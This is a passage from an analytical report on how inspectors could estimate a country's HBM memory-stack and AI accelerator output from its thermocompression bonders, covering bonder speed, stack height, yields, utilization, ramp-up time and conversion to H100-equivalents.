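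Four heads may not deliver four times the output of one, because they can delay each other. Kulicke & Soffa specified a dry cycle, which excludes the bonding itself, of under 1.3 seconds. Two heads at that pace would handle more than 5,500 dies an hour, but the sprint speed for two heads was 3,500, so something in the machine was already slowing them down. Such delays should matter less in film-based bonding, where a head spends most of its time heating and cooling, than in tacking, where it soon needs another die.

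Sales records are not enough to determine the number of heads, so inspectors would need model numbers as well as invoices. TrendForce (2026) reported in June that SK Hynix had ordered bonders worth 44.2 billion won from Hanmi, which at an estimated 3 billion won each would be about 15 machines. Hanwha's SFM5 Expert brought in more than 90 billion won in 2025, according to Jo, a Korean business reporter. At the same price, that would be 30 machines, but SK Hynix reportedly paid more for Hanwha's bonders than for Hanmi's, so the true number may be lower.

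Inspectors would also need to exclude bonders that do not stack memory. Intel owned nearly 300 thermocompression bonders in 2022, by SemiAnalysis' count, and used them to package processors, including many that a cheaper process could have handled. Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026) describes a bulk order from contract packaging companies for bonders that attach AI chips to substrates. If an inspector mistook 50 of these for memory bonders, the example's formula would overestimate output by 1.4 million accelerators.

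### Why an old bonder still counts

Export controls restrict sales to China of advanced bonders, including Hanmi's machines for HBM3. But as Patel and colleagues pointed out, running older machines slowly costs little.

A rough calculation supports them. SemiAnalysis put the price of an advanced bonder at about $1.25 million in 2022. If a factory spreads that over five years at 60% utilization, the machine costs 8 cents per bond at 600 bonds an hour and 16 cents at 300. An accelerator with eight 12-high stacks needs 96 memory bonds, so halving the speed adds about $8 to its cost, plus some extra labor and floor space. For comparison, an H100 cost around $31,000 in 2025.

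Slow bonders take up more room, because a factory needs two at 300 bonds an hour to replace one at 600. That may be a nuisance for a company competing on price, but it would hardly stop a government that wanted accelerators. In the example, one bonder at half speed still supports almost 14,000 accelerators a year. Inspectors who counted only current models would miss these slower machines.

A bonder may also be unable to make a particular product at any speed. Patel and colleagues report that a batch of ASMPT bonders that SK Hynix ordered in 2024 did not work for its 12-high HBM3E, the generation then in demand. The same machines might have been adequate for shorter stacks. China's CXMT planned to begin mass production with 8-high stacks of the much older HBM2, for which older bonders should be good enough.

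### Stack height

Each DRAM die in a stack needs its own bond, so a bonder running at a fixed speed can make half as many 16-high stacks as 8-high stacks.

In the example, 100 bonders running every hour of the year would make:

**100 × 600 × 8,760 ÷ 12 = 43.8 million stacks**

This is an upper bound because it assumes that the bonders never stop and that every stack works. At the example's 60% utilization, the same machines start 26.3 million stacks. The table repeats the calculation for other bonder speeds and stack heights.

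| Bonds per hour | 8-high stacks a year | 12-high stacks a year | 16-high stacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 32.9 million | 21.9 million | 16.4 million |
| 600 | 65.7 million | 43.8 million | 32.9 million |
| 1,000 | 109.5 million | 73.0 million | 54.8 million |

With the same number of machines, the highest ceiling is almost seven times the lowest. Some combinations of bonder speed and stack height also give the same output. A factory making 32.9 million stacks could be running slow bonders on 8-high stacks or bonders twice as fast on 16-high stacks. If the dies were the same, each 16-high stack would hold twice as much memory.

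Stack height is easier to establish than bonder speed. Inspectors can cut open a sample stack or look up the product's specification, and only a few heights are in use at a time. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) reported in August that SK Hynix was mass-producing 12-high HBM4 while customers tested the 16-high version. An inspector in late 2026 would expect mostly 12-high stacks from the newest lines but would have to watch for a move to 16-high.

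Taller stacks do not necessarily reduce accelerator output. With eight stacks per accelerator, moving from 12-high to 16-high memory raises the number of bonds from 96 to 128, and output falls by a quarter. But a designer who needed only a certain amount of memory could replace the eight 12-high stacks with six 16-high ones, which also take 96 bonds. The accelerator would then lose a quarter of its memory bandwidth if each stack ran at the same speed.

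Taller stacks may also slow the bonder itself. The whole stack must fit within 775 micrometers, the thickness of a standard logic wafer, so each added layer requires thinner dies or narrower gaps. The gaps in SK Hynix's 16-high HBM4 are half as wide as those in the 12-high version. Thin dies bend easily, and Garrou describes how heat from a new bond can remelt the solder of the die below, letting that die spring back out of shape. Besi's bonder accepts separate settings for each layer of a stack, so a factory can use a gentler, slower cycle where needed. Placement also has to become more precise. Eitan expects ASMPT's accuracy to improve from about 2 micrometers to under 0.8, and more accurate placement usually takes longer.

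Some new methods might offset this. ASMPT has worked with a large memory maker to produce a 16-high sample without flux, using plasma inside the bonder to clean the metal, and Eitan expects new heaters to shorten the temperature cycle. But TrendForce (2026) reported in January that SK Hynix had evaluated fluxless bonding for its 16-high HBM4 and judged it premature on performance and cost. Hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder bumps, would be a bigger change. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *ASML Is Building a Hybrid Bonding Tool*, do not expect memory makers to adopt it for HBM before 2029, if ever, partly because present machines finish at most one wafer an hour. Until they adopt it, estimates of HBM output still depend on counting thermocompression bonders.

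No one has published a measurement of how much a bonder slows down on 16-high stacks. If the machines in the example slowed by a quarter, they would make 450 bonds an hour, and their maximum output would fall from 32.9 million to 24.6 million 16-high stacks a year.

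## Losses to defects in stacking and packaging

If the example's 100 bonders ran all year without stopping, they would start 43.8 million 12-high stacks. Some of those stacks would be defective, and so would some of the accelerators built from the good ones. Factories find defects at four points in production, and the later they find one, the more good work they discard.

| Where the defect appears | What the factory throws away | Memory bonds wasted |
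|---|---|---|
| In a DRAM die, before stacking | One die | None |
| In a bond, partway up a stack | The base die and every DRAM die already on it | Up to 12 |
| In a finished stack, at its final test | The base die and 12 DRAM dies | 12 |
| In a finished package | Eight good stacks, the logic dies, the interposer and usually the substrate | 96 |

If the factory finds a bad DRAM die before stacking, the die uses wafer capacity but no bonder time. If 80% of dies worked and the factory stacked them untested, only 7% of its 12-high stacks would be free of bad dies.

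Bad logic dies also waste only material. Epoch AI puts the yield of advanced logic dies at 50–85%, with lower yields for larger dies because each has more area where a defect can land. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimeters work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies working. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950.

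An estimate based on the number of bonders should exclude dies that fail before stacking, but it has to include every later failure because each one wastes bonds.

### From yield per layer to stack yield

In the simplest model, every layer has the same chance of success and one bad layer ruins the stack. The chances then multiply:

**stack yield = (yield per layer)^(stack height)**

| Yield per layer | 8-high | 12-high | 16-high |
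|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92.3% | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 98% | 85.1% | 78.5% | 72.4% |
| 97% | 78.4% | 69.4% | 61.4% |

At the example's yield of 99% per layer, 38.8 million of the maximum 43.8 million stacks would be good. At 98%, only 34.4 million would be good, and the example's final figure would drop from 2.77 million accelerators to 2.45 million. With taller stacks, the bonders start fewer stacks and a smaller share of them work. The same machines could start 32.9 million 16-high stacks, of which 28 million would be good at 99% per layer.

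A finished stack can fail even if every bond is sound, for instance because too little power reaches the upper dies. The example's 1% loss per layer includes such failures.

Patel and colleagues use the same formula but warn that it is too simple. A slight tilt that does no harm after a few layers can become unacceptable near the top, so later layers may fail more often than early ones. A factory with an 88.6% yield on 12-high stacks should therefore expect less than the 85.1% the formula predicts when it first moves to 16-high.

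When defects cluster in a few stacks, by contrast, more stacks work than the average yield suggests. Suppose nine stacks in ten have a yield of 99.9% per layer, and the tenth, from a contaminated batch, has 90.9%. The average is still 99%, but 92% of the stacks work. Chen and Gupta (2025), in *YAP+*, a yield model for hybrid bonding, criticize earlier models for treating bonding yield as a constant. They describe how a particle one micrometer thick can open a void hundreds of micrometers wide, breaking many connections at once.

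Designers can also add spare connections. These help against voids, but Chen and Gupta expect them to do little against misalignment, which will usually break a connection and its nearby spare together. Today's HBM uses solder bumps, which are much larger than the copper pads in their model, so their results apply to it only in general terms.

Testing between layers affects bonder use more than yield. If a factory could abandon each stack at its first bad layer, the average stack at 99% yield per layer would take 11.4 bonds instead of 12, only 5% fewer. At 90% per layer it would take 7.2, and the same bonders would make two-thirds more good stacks than without testing. Producers with low yields therefore have the most to gain from these tests. Testing between layers would be difficult with mass reflow, which leaves the joints unfinished until the end.

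### Published yields for HBM

Memory makers rarely publish their yields. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that HBM4 had beaten its planned yield, but it has released no figure, according to Yang's *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (2026). Outsiders rely on press reports, most of which quote unnamed industry sources. For HBM4, these include TrendForce's *Samsung's HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026), Kwon's *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화* (2026), and Jo Min-gyo's *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상* (2026). Coverage of China's CXMT includes Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, and Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025).

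| Maker | Product | Reported yield | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | HBM4 | Below 60% | February 2026 | TrendForce |
| Samsung | HBM4 | About 70% | July 2026 | Kwon |
| Samsung | HBM4 | 80% | August 2026 | TrendForce |
| SK Hynix | HBM4 | 80% range | August 2026 | TrendForce |
| SK Hynix | HBM4 | Mid-60s | November 6, 2026 | Jo Min-gyo |
| SK Hynix | HBM4 | Above 70% | November 12, 2026 | Yang |
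| SK Hynix | Probably HBM3E | About 70% | October 2026 | Popa |
| CXMT | HBM3 | Up to 40% until mid-2026 (forecast) | Late 2025 | Zakaria |
| CXMT | HBM3E | 20–30% | October 2026 | Popa |

Yield figures for Micron are scarcer. In August 2025, when HBM3E was the current generation, Patel and colleagues ranked Samsung's yields below those of SK Hynix and Micron but gave no numbers.

The three yield estimates for SK Hynix's HBM4 range from about 65% to over 80%, although all date from the same four months. Yield is unlikely to fall by 15 points while a company is reporting better results than planned, so the sources are probably guessing or measuring different things. If the figures described stacking alone, the higher one would mean 23% more good stacks from the same bonders than the lower one.

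Yield estimates for a single DRAM die can disagree just as much. Kwon writes that yield for the die in Samsung's HBM4 had passed 80% early in 2026, whereas TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026) cites an April estimate of below 60%. The estimates may differ because they are based on different tests. TweakTown's *Samsung's 1c DRAM yields leap* quotes an insider who gave separate targets for the same die, 60% in cold tests and 70–80% in hot ones.

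The largest ambiguity is whether a published yield includes bad dies that never reached a bonder. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives CXMT an overall yield of 20%, with 30% at the front end, where the company makes DRAM wafers, and 70% at the back end, where it stacks and packages the dies. The product of the two is 21%, close to the overall figure. The site is minor and its description of the split is unclear, so the numbers need confirmation. If they are right, an inspector who used 20% as the stack yield in the formula, instead of 70%, would underestimate output by a factor of 3.5.

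The split would also fit Patel and colleagues' view that HBM makers lose more at the front end than in stacking. Tom's Hardware expected that stacking, bonding and bending could limit Chinese supply even if the DRAM dies were good.

The example's stack yield of 88.6% is compatible with an overall yield of 70% if about 79% of DRAM dies pass their tests. If 70% were the yield of stacking alone, the same 100 bonders would support 2.18 million accelerators instead of 2.77 million.

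### When a package fails

Packaging yields are higher than stacking yields, but each packaging failure destroys more. In the example, 5% of 2.91 million packages fail, destroying almost 1.2 million good memory stacks. Five of the 100 bonders would have spent the whole year making those stacks.

Epoch AI estimates the yield of CoWoS-S, the older form with a solid silicon interposer, at 95–99%. Nvidia's Hopper accelerators and those of AMD, Google and Amazon use this process. Nvidia's Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a newer and more complex form for larger packages, and Epoch AI assumes its yield is still somewhat lower. The example's 95% is therefore a conservative estimate for a mature CoWoS-S line but may be a little high for a package with eight stacks and two large logic dies.

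Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei's accelerators. In the example, that would reduce output to 2.33 million, and a more pessimistic 70% would reduce it to 2.04 million. Both yields are assumptions, and a well-run Chinese line could do better.

Huawei plans to get more performance by putting more silicon in each package, which makes packaging yield harder to maintain because every extra die or memory stack adds another chance of failure. If each placement succeeded 99.5% of the time, a package with ten parts would have a yield of 95.1%, and one with 16 parts would have a yield of 92.3%. Each failure of the larger package would also waste more good parts.

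### How yields rise after a product starts

Fixing a packaging problem can quickly raise accelerator output without changing the number of tools an inspector would count. CoWoS-L, the packaging used for Blackwell, started with lower yields than CoWoS-S. According to Epoch AI, a change to a mask, one of the patterned plates used to print a chip's layers, resolved the problem by late 2024. Yields kept improving through 2025.

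Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from below 60% to 80% in six months, beating the company's target for the end of 2026. Reports collected by TrendForce give different causes. One attributes the gain to progress with film-based bonding, in which case each bonder may be making up to a third more good stacks than in February. Another cites better DRAM dies, which would let Samsung make the same number of stacks from fewer wafers but would not increase each bonder's output. An inspector could not tell which had happened from the headline yield alone.

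Some of this learning happens before a product goes on sale. In June 2025, TrendForce reported that test yields for Samsung's new DRAM die had reached 50–70%, up from below 30% the year before. Financial News' *Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%* (2026) reports a similar figure from reliability tests of Samsung's next generation of memory, which had not yet launched.

Chinese firms may take longer to raise their yields. Zakaria links CXMT's low expected yield partly to its switch to mass reflow. SK Hynix spent years developing the epoxy for that process with the Japanese firm NAMICS, which supplies it exclusively, and CXMT would probably need years of similar work with its own supplier. But a country could solve such problems on its declared lines and then use the same recipe on an undeclared one. The undeclared line would still need time to tune its tools and train its staff,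 but inspectors should not assume that its yields would be as low as those of the country's first attempt.

### Why poor yield does not rule out production

CXMT decided to start making HBM3E even though only 20–30% of its chips worked. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes the decision to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on importing equipment. Hüber, in *20-30 % Yield*, writes that production might still be profitable because Chinese buyers have limited access to HBM and demand is high. A government building a secret reserve would not need to make a profit, so an inspector cannot rule out a production line just because its yield would ruin a commercial firm.

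The extra cost would be small for a government. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia H200 costs $3,480 to manufacture. If half of all packages failed, each working accelerator would cost about $7,000, less than a quarter of what an H100 sold for in 2025.

Poor yield requires more machines and materials. At a stack yield of 30%, a hidden line making 30,000 accelerators a year would need three or four bonders instead of little more than one, and almost three times as many DRAM dies. Those dies may be harder to obtain than the money. In late November 2026, a month after the reports about CXMT's plans, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

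A government might also keep parts that a company would scrap. Epoch AI calculates that an Ascend 950DT with one of its four memory stacks dead would have 108 gigabytes of memory instead of 144, and three-quarters of the bandwidth. Epoch AI uses this to show that Huawei's 96-gigabyte version is probably not a defective part, but a secret data center could still use a chip with a dead stack.

Inspectors would need to check the scrap as well as the machines. If the country in the example reported a stack yield of 80% when the true figure was 88.6%, it could divert about 2.3 million good stacks a year, enough for 270,000 accelerators. Press estimates of SK Hynix's HBM4 yield differ by more than 8.6 percentage points, so the false figure would not look suspicious on its own.

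## Running hours, shifts and the ramp-up of new lines

If the example's 100 bonders ran for all 8,760 hours of the year, they could make 38.8 million good stacks after losses in stacking. At 60% utilization, they would make 23.3 million. Utilization is hard to verify because it depends on what happens when no inspector is in the factory. If each bonder ran 31 minutes a day longer than the country declared, the extra stacks would be enough for 100,000 accelerators a year.

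### How a bonder spends the year

Chip factories classify each machine's time under E10, a standard published by the trade association SEMI. E10 defines six states, and every hour of the year belongs to exactly one of them. The descriptions below follow FabTime (2009), a newsletter for factory managers. The hours are invented to show one way of arriving at 60%.

| State | What the bonder is doing | Hours | Share of the year |
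|---|---|---|---|
| Nonscheduled | Standing unused during a holiday or an unstaffed shift | 0 | 0% |
| Unscheduled downtime | Waiting for repair, in repair, or in tests afterward | 701 | 8% |
| Scheduled downtime | In maintenance or setup | 876 | 10% |
| Engineering | Running experiments | 438 | 5% |
| Standby | Ready to run, but short of operators, dies or other equipment | 1,489 | 17% |
| Productive | Making product | 5,256 | 60% |

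Utilization in the formula is productive hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, but factories also calculate it in other ways. SEMI's standard includes total utilization, which is measured against the whole year, and operational utilization, which excludes nonscheduled time. A factory that opened for one weekday shift could report an operational utilization of 60% although its bonders made product for only 14% of the year. FabTime divides productive time by productive plus standby time, which gives the bonder in the table a utilization of 78%. An inspector who put 78% into the formula would expect 3.6 million accelerators instead of 2.77 million.

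According to Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification*, factories may also split the six states into sub-states of their own, so inspectors would need the factory's definitions as well as its hours. The obvious way to hide production is to log it as engineering time. The standard, as quoted in INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*, defines this as time when the machine is in working order but engineers are using it for experiments. Stacks made in experiments may still be good. If the bonders in the example spent all their engineering hours on ordinary production, they would add enough memory for 230,000 accelerators a year. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the logs with the number of DRAM dies the factory used.

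### Shifts and reported utilization

A bonder can make product only while the factory is open. The table assumes eight-hour shifts, 52 working weeks a year and bonders that make product for 60% of the staffed time.

| Shift pattern | Staffed hours a year | Utilization | Accelerators in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift on weekdays | 2,080 | 14% | 0.7 million |
| Two shifts on weekdays | 4,160 | 28% | 1.3 million |
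| Three shifts on weekdays | 6,240 | 43% | 2.0 million |
| Continuous, with rotating crews | 8,760 | 60% | 2.8 million |

A factory that runs continuously must staff 168 hours a week, which takes four crews averaging 42 hours each. An inspector could therefore use staff rosters to help check a claim that a factory closes at weekends.

Memory makers run continuously. SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1*, a document for its 2026 share offering, describes the company's fabs as operating "at full utilization", 24 hours a day and 365 days a year, in three shifts. The company does maintenance during production, so some machines are down while others run. "Full utilization" must therefore mean that the factory as a whole has no spare capacity. The description covers the wafer fabs. SK Hynix lists its assembly and testing plants separately and gives no hours for them, but a stacking line that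 closed at weekends would need more bonders to keep up with the fabs.

Packaging contractors publish utilization rates. The Taiwanese contractor ASE ran its packaging and testing lines at a percentage of capacity in the high 70s in the third quarter of 2025 (Lapedus, *Q3 '25 Packaging/Test Earnings*) and at around 80% in the fourth (TechInsights, *Company Earnings*, 2026). The rate was about 80% again in early 2026, but ASE's head of investor relations, Kenneth Hsiang, told analysts that this could be "slightly misleading" (transcript in MarketBeat, *ASE Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Report*, 2026). ASE was installing advanced lines that would earn most of their revenue in the fourth quarter and consolidating older ones, and both pulled the average down. An average can also hide differences between products. Lapedus notes that ASE's advanced packaging lines were full in the third quarter of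 2025, when the company-wide rate was in the high 70s.

ASE probably measures its output against what its lines can make in normal operation, not against what they could make running every hour of the year. If a line in normal operation is productive for 75% of the year, running it at 80% of capacity gives a utilization of 60% as the formula defines it. An inspector who used the 80% directly would overestimate output by a third.

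No public source gives the calendar utilization of HBM bonders at any company named here, so the 60% figure is an assumption. The low case divides it by 1.4, and the high case multiplies it by 1.4.

| Utilization | Good stacks a year | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 16.7 million | 1.98 million |
| 60% | 23.3 million | 2.77 million |
| 84% | 32.6 million | 3.87 million |

The low case matches a factory that runs day and night but closes at weekends. Eliminating all standby and engineering time would bring the bonder in the first table to 82%, and reaching the high case would also require slightly less downtime. The two cases differ by 1.9 million accelerators, nearly twice the largest of the three hidden stockpiles considered earlier.

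### From an order to full production

A new bonder adds nothing to output for months after the sale. Hanmi disclosed SK Hynix's order for about 15 machines on June 8, 2026, with supply running through early September, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix orders new equipment worth $28.7 mil. for next-gen HBM4* (2026). Those three months are short compared with the wait of more than a year that SK Hynix warns investors it can face for high-end equipment when demand is high. Waits for bonders may also lengthen, since *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Hanmi's warning that demand could outstrip supply from 2027.

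Packaging tools also need floor space in a finished building before they can run. SK Hynix was running out of room for HBM production in April 2025, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025). The same report describes an order from Micron for about 50 bonders, three months after Micron broke ground on a packaging line in Singapore. It is unclear whether those bonders were for Singapore. If they were, an inspector who counted them from the invoice date would have added 1.4 million accelerators a year to the estimate while the building was still under construction.

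SK Hynix's M15X memory factory in Cheongju, South Korea, shows how long it takes to build a plant and raise its output. The company spent two years on construction before it opened the cleanroom in October 2025 and began moving in equipment, The Asia Business Daily reported that month. It started its first wafers in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) relays a plan for 40,000 wafers a month in the second half of 2026 and about 80,000 in 2027, more than three years after construction began. Packaging plants are no faster; SK Hynix announced one in Indiana in 2024 and expects it to start operating in the second half of 2028.

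After the machines are installed, engineers have to tune them, and the customer has to approve the product. Hsiang said that ASE must install its most advanced lines as complete sets of different machines, whereas it can add simpler equipment a few units at a time. The complete lines take longer to tune. They were still being tuned and qualified in April 2026, and ASE expected most of their revenue in the fourth quarter.

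Announcements of "mass production" are a poor guide to when this stage ends. The Korea Times dates mass production of SK Hynix's HBM4 to September 2025. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2026 that all three memory makers had passed Nvidia's HBM4 tests and were now moving into mass production. SK Hynix may have passed well before June, but an estimate based on full output from September 2025 could still have been months early.

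If a line takes *d* months to start and then climbs steadily to its full rate over *r* months, its output in the first year, as a share of a full year's, is:

**first-year share = (12 − d − r ÷ 2) ÷ 12**

This holds as long as the climb ends within the year. With three months of installation and qualification and a six-month climb, the share is 50%. A hundred new bonders like those in the example would supply 1.38 million accelerators in their first year.

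Growth causes a similar error in estimates of existing capacity if an analyst multiplies the year-end monthly rate by 12. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, TSMC could have processed about 645,000 wafers during 2025. Multiplying December's rate by 12 gives 840,000, which is 30% too high. The same calculation would have been 44% too high for 2024, when capacity grew by a larger percentage.

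A secret line might ramp up faster or slower than these. A government that used its own accelerators could skip the customer's approval, but it would have trouble getting help from the toolmakers. Hanmi had about 60 service engineers at SK Hynix before it withdrew them in April 2025, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025).

### From the memory stack to the finished chip

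Even on a mature line, accelerators ship well after the bonds in them are made. Epoch AI assumes that a package and its memory enter CoWoS about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships, with a range of six to ten weeks for the packaging. The memory maker has to stack and test the HBM before that. The total delay from the start of DRAM wafer processing is perhaps five months.

At the example's rate, eight weeks of production is about 425,000 accelerators, and five months is 1.15 million. On a line with steady output, the delay does not change the annual total, because accelerators from last year's stacks replace those that will be finished next year. A new line has no stacks from the previous year, so the delay lowers its first-year total. An inspector who compared the first year's bonds with the first year's finished accelerators would find a shortfall of at least 425,000 that were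 still unfinished. A country could also claim that diverted stacks were still being processed, and the inspector would have to count the unfinished packages to disprove it.

### Bonders that stack no HBM

Some of the bonders in a factory may be idle or doing other work. In March 2025, SK Hynix ordered bonders worth 21 billion won from Hanwha, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supplied to SK Hynix HBM Lines*, which would be seven machines at about 3 billion won each. In December, TrendForce's sources said that Hanwha's bonders were not in use. If all seven were idle, counting them would overstate the example's output by 194,000 accelerators a year. But TrendForce's report was about HBM4, so the machines may have been stacking HBM3E.

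Reports about an earlier purchase contradict each other. Patel and colleagues reported that a batch of ASMPT bonders was unusable for 12-high HBM3E. TrendForce, describing what appears to be the same batch, relays SK Hynix's statement that the machines helped it mass-produce that product. There were dozens of these machines, and an analyst relying on press reports could count all of them or none.

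Other bonders go to customers outside the memory business. Lee Hyung-doo's *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보* (September 2026) reported that Hanmi had begun supplying bonders to a Taiwanese chip foundry for assembling AI chips on interposers. The size of the contract is secret, but Lee estimates that it fell just below the level at which Hanmi would have had to disclose it. Such a sale would therefore not appear in public filings.

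Factories also keep machines for research, for training and as spares. If 20 of the example's 100 bonders were spares and the other 80 ran for 75% of the year, the average for all 100 would still be 60%. An inspector can estimate output from 100 machines at 60% or 80 at 75%, but using 80 at 60% would subtract the spares' idle time twice and underestimate output by a fifth. An operator could also run the spares in a secret building without reducing the declared line's output.

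### How much a bonder really makes

Dividing a company's output by its number of bonders would test the assumed speed and hours together. SK Hynix comes closest to having both numbers on record. TrendForce's sources counted about fifty bonders on its HBM4 lines in December 2025, roughly half of them from ASMPT. The company does not report its output in stacks, but sales by its largest customer, Nvidia, allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators in 2025, which would have used 36 million stacks at eight each. Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Registration filing summary* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at 56.4% in early 2026. If it supplied the same share of Nvidia's memory in 2025, it made 20.3 million stacks for Nvidia.

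Fifty bonders would then have made 406,000 good stacks each, compared with 233,000 in the example. For 12-high stacks at the example's yield, each machine would have had to place 628 dies every hour of the year, which a bonder rated at 600 cannot do. The fifty machines probably made few of these stacks, because they were making HBM4, which was new, while most of the accelerators Nvidia sold that year used older memory made on other bonders.

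The size of the whole fleet is less certain. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor, Steady Orders for HBM TC Bonder*, SK Hynix had ordered bonders worth 358.7 billion won from Hanmi by June 2024. At 3 billion won each, that is about 120 machines. Counting the dozens from ASMPT as 30 more gives 150 bonders and 135,000 stacks per bonder. At 600 bonds an hour, these machines would have been productive for only 35% of the year.

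SK Hynix's reported capacity suggests a higher output than Nvidia's sales do. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) puts the company's capacity for making the vertical connections in HBM at "150K" in 2025, and the industry normally gives this capacity in wafers per month. With 600 dies per wafer, an overall yield of 70% and 12-high stacks, that would allow 63 million good stacks a year, three times the estimate from Nvidia's sales.

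TrendForce's sources expected SK Hynix to order about 100 bonders in March 2026 as it expanded its M15X factory. If these bonders handled all of the factory's wafers, with the same dies and yield as above, the result of this comparison would depend on which stage of the expansion they were meant for.

| Basis | Bonders | Good stacks a year | Stacks per bonder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 100 | 23.3 million | 233,000 |
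| Nvidia's 2025 sales, HBM4 bonders only | 50 | 20.3 million | 406,000 |
| Nvidia's 2025 sales, estimated fleet | 150 | 20.3 million | 135,000 |
| Wafer capacity in 2025, estimated fleet | 150 | 63 million | 420,000 |
| M15X at 40,000 wafers a month | 100 | 16.8 million | 168,000 |
| M15X at 80,000 wafers a month | 100 | 33.6 million | 336,000 |

All of these figures are uncertain. SK Hynix sells to customers other than Nvidia, and some of Nvidia's older models have fewer than eight stacks. The estimated fleet omits whatever SK Hynix bought from Hanmi after June 2024, so the true output per bonder may be lower. The wafer figure is capacity, which SK Hynix may not have used in full, and M15X may also make memory that needs no stacking. Even without the unrealistic case of fifty bonders, the results range from 135,000 to 420,000. The example falls well inside that range, but the range is wide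 enough to fit a quite different speed or utilization too.

### Why surge capacity matters

An investor forecasting a company's sales needs its usual production rate, but an inspector looking for cheating needs the highest rate the machines could sustain, because a government can postpone maintenance, cancel experiments and hire more crews. Moving from 60% to 84% in the example would yield another 1.1 million accelerators a year, or 277,000 in three months, without any new bonders for the inspector to find.

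Commercial factories had little of this reserve in 2026. SK Hynix says its fabs are full. Hsiang said in April that ASE's capacity was finite and that the company had limited ability to bring it forward. By the summer, every customer was asking ASE for more than it could supply, according to StatementDog's transcript of the next earnings call, *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

A treaty that capped production would bring back the spare capacity that market demand has used up. If the cap allowed the country in the example one million accelerators a year, its 100 bonders would need to run only 22% of the time. Running them 84% of the time for less than ten days could then produce the memory for another 100,000 accelerators. Monthly visits could miss this, so the parties might want idle bonders sealed or removed.

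The country would still need the other parts for the extra accelerators, and packaging would take weeks more, during which inspectors might notice. The country could also store the stacks and package them later. It is uncertain how long a factory could stay at 84%, because postponed maintenance eventually causes breakdowns. A short surge each year would avoid much of that problem.

Using the surge rate as the ceiling makes it harder to clear an honest country. A country that made and declared 2.77 million accelerators would still be 1.1 million below what its machines could produce at 84%. Without reliable records of when each bonder ran, inspectors could not tell whether idle time or a hidden stockpile explained the difference.

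## From stacks and interposer wafers to accelerators

However many hours the bonders run, what they produce is memory stacks, which a packaging plant still has to turn into accelerators. In the example, 60% utilization gives 23.3 million good stacks. At eight stacks per accelerator and a packaging yield of 95%, the result is:

**23.3 million ÷ 8 × 0.95 = 2.77 million accelerators a year**

That is about 27,700 per bonder, so a country that wanted a million accelerators in a single year would need about 36 such machines.

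On a mature line, packaging yield has little effect on this result. The yield reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) would raise the example only to 2.85 million. The number of stacks per accelerator, which depends on the designer, matters far more.

### What the same stacks can become

An inspector can often infer the number of stacks from the amount of memory. Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes in four stacks, or 16 gigabytes each, so the 910C, with 128 gigabytes of the same kind of memory, should have eight. This inference can be wrong when a maker changes the capacity of its stacks. Huawei lists the Ascend 950DT with either 96 or 144 gigabytes but gives both versions the same bandwidth, so both probably have four stacks, with less memory per stack in the smaller version.

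Epoch AI converts accelerators into H100-equivalents using total processing power, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second and the H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a B300 counts as 3.4 H100s. Epoch AI's total for Huawei's 2026 output implies that a 910C counts as about 0.8 H100s. The figures below for Nvidia's Rubin, AMD's MI355X and Google's TPU v7 are based on the makers' published specifications.

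| Accelerator | HBM stacks | H100-equivalents each | Accelerators from 23.3 million stacks | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 8.8 | 2.77 million | 24 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 3.4 | 2.77 million | 9.4 million |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 2.5 | 2.77 million | 7.0 million |
| Google TPU v7 | 8 | 2.3 | 2.77 million | 6.4 million |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4 | 0.5 | 5.53 million | 2.8 million |
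| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 | 0.8 | 2.77 million | 2.2 million |

The same number of stacks supports eleven times as much computing power in Rubins as in 910Cs. Most of that difference comes from the logic dies, which a count of bonders does not measure. The same number of stacks is also enough for twice as many 950DTs as 910Cs, but the 950DTs provide only about a quarter more computing power in total.

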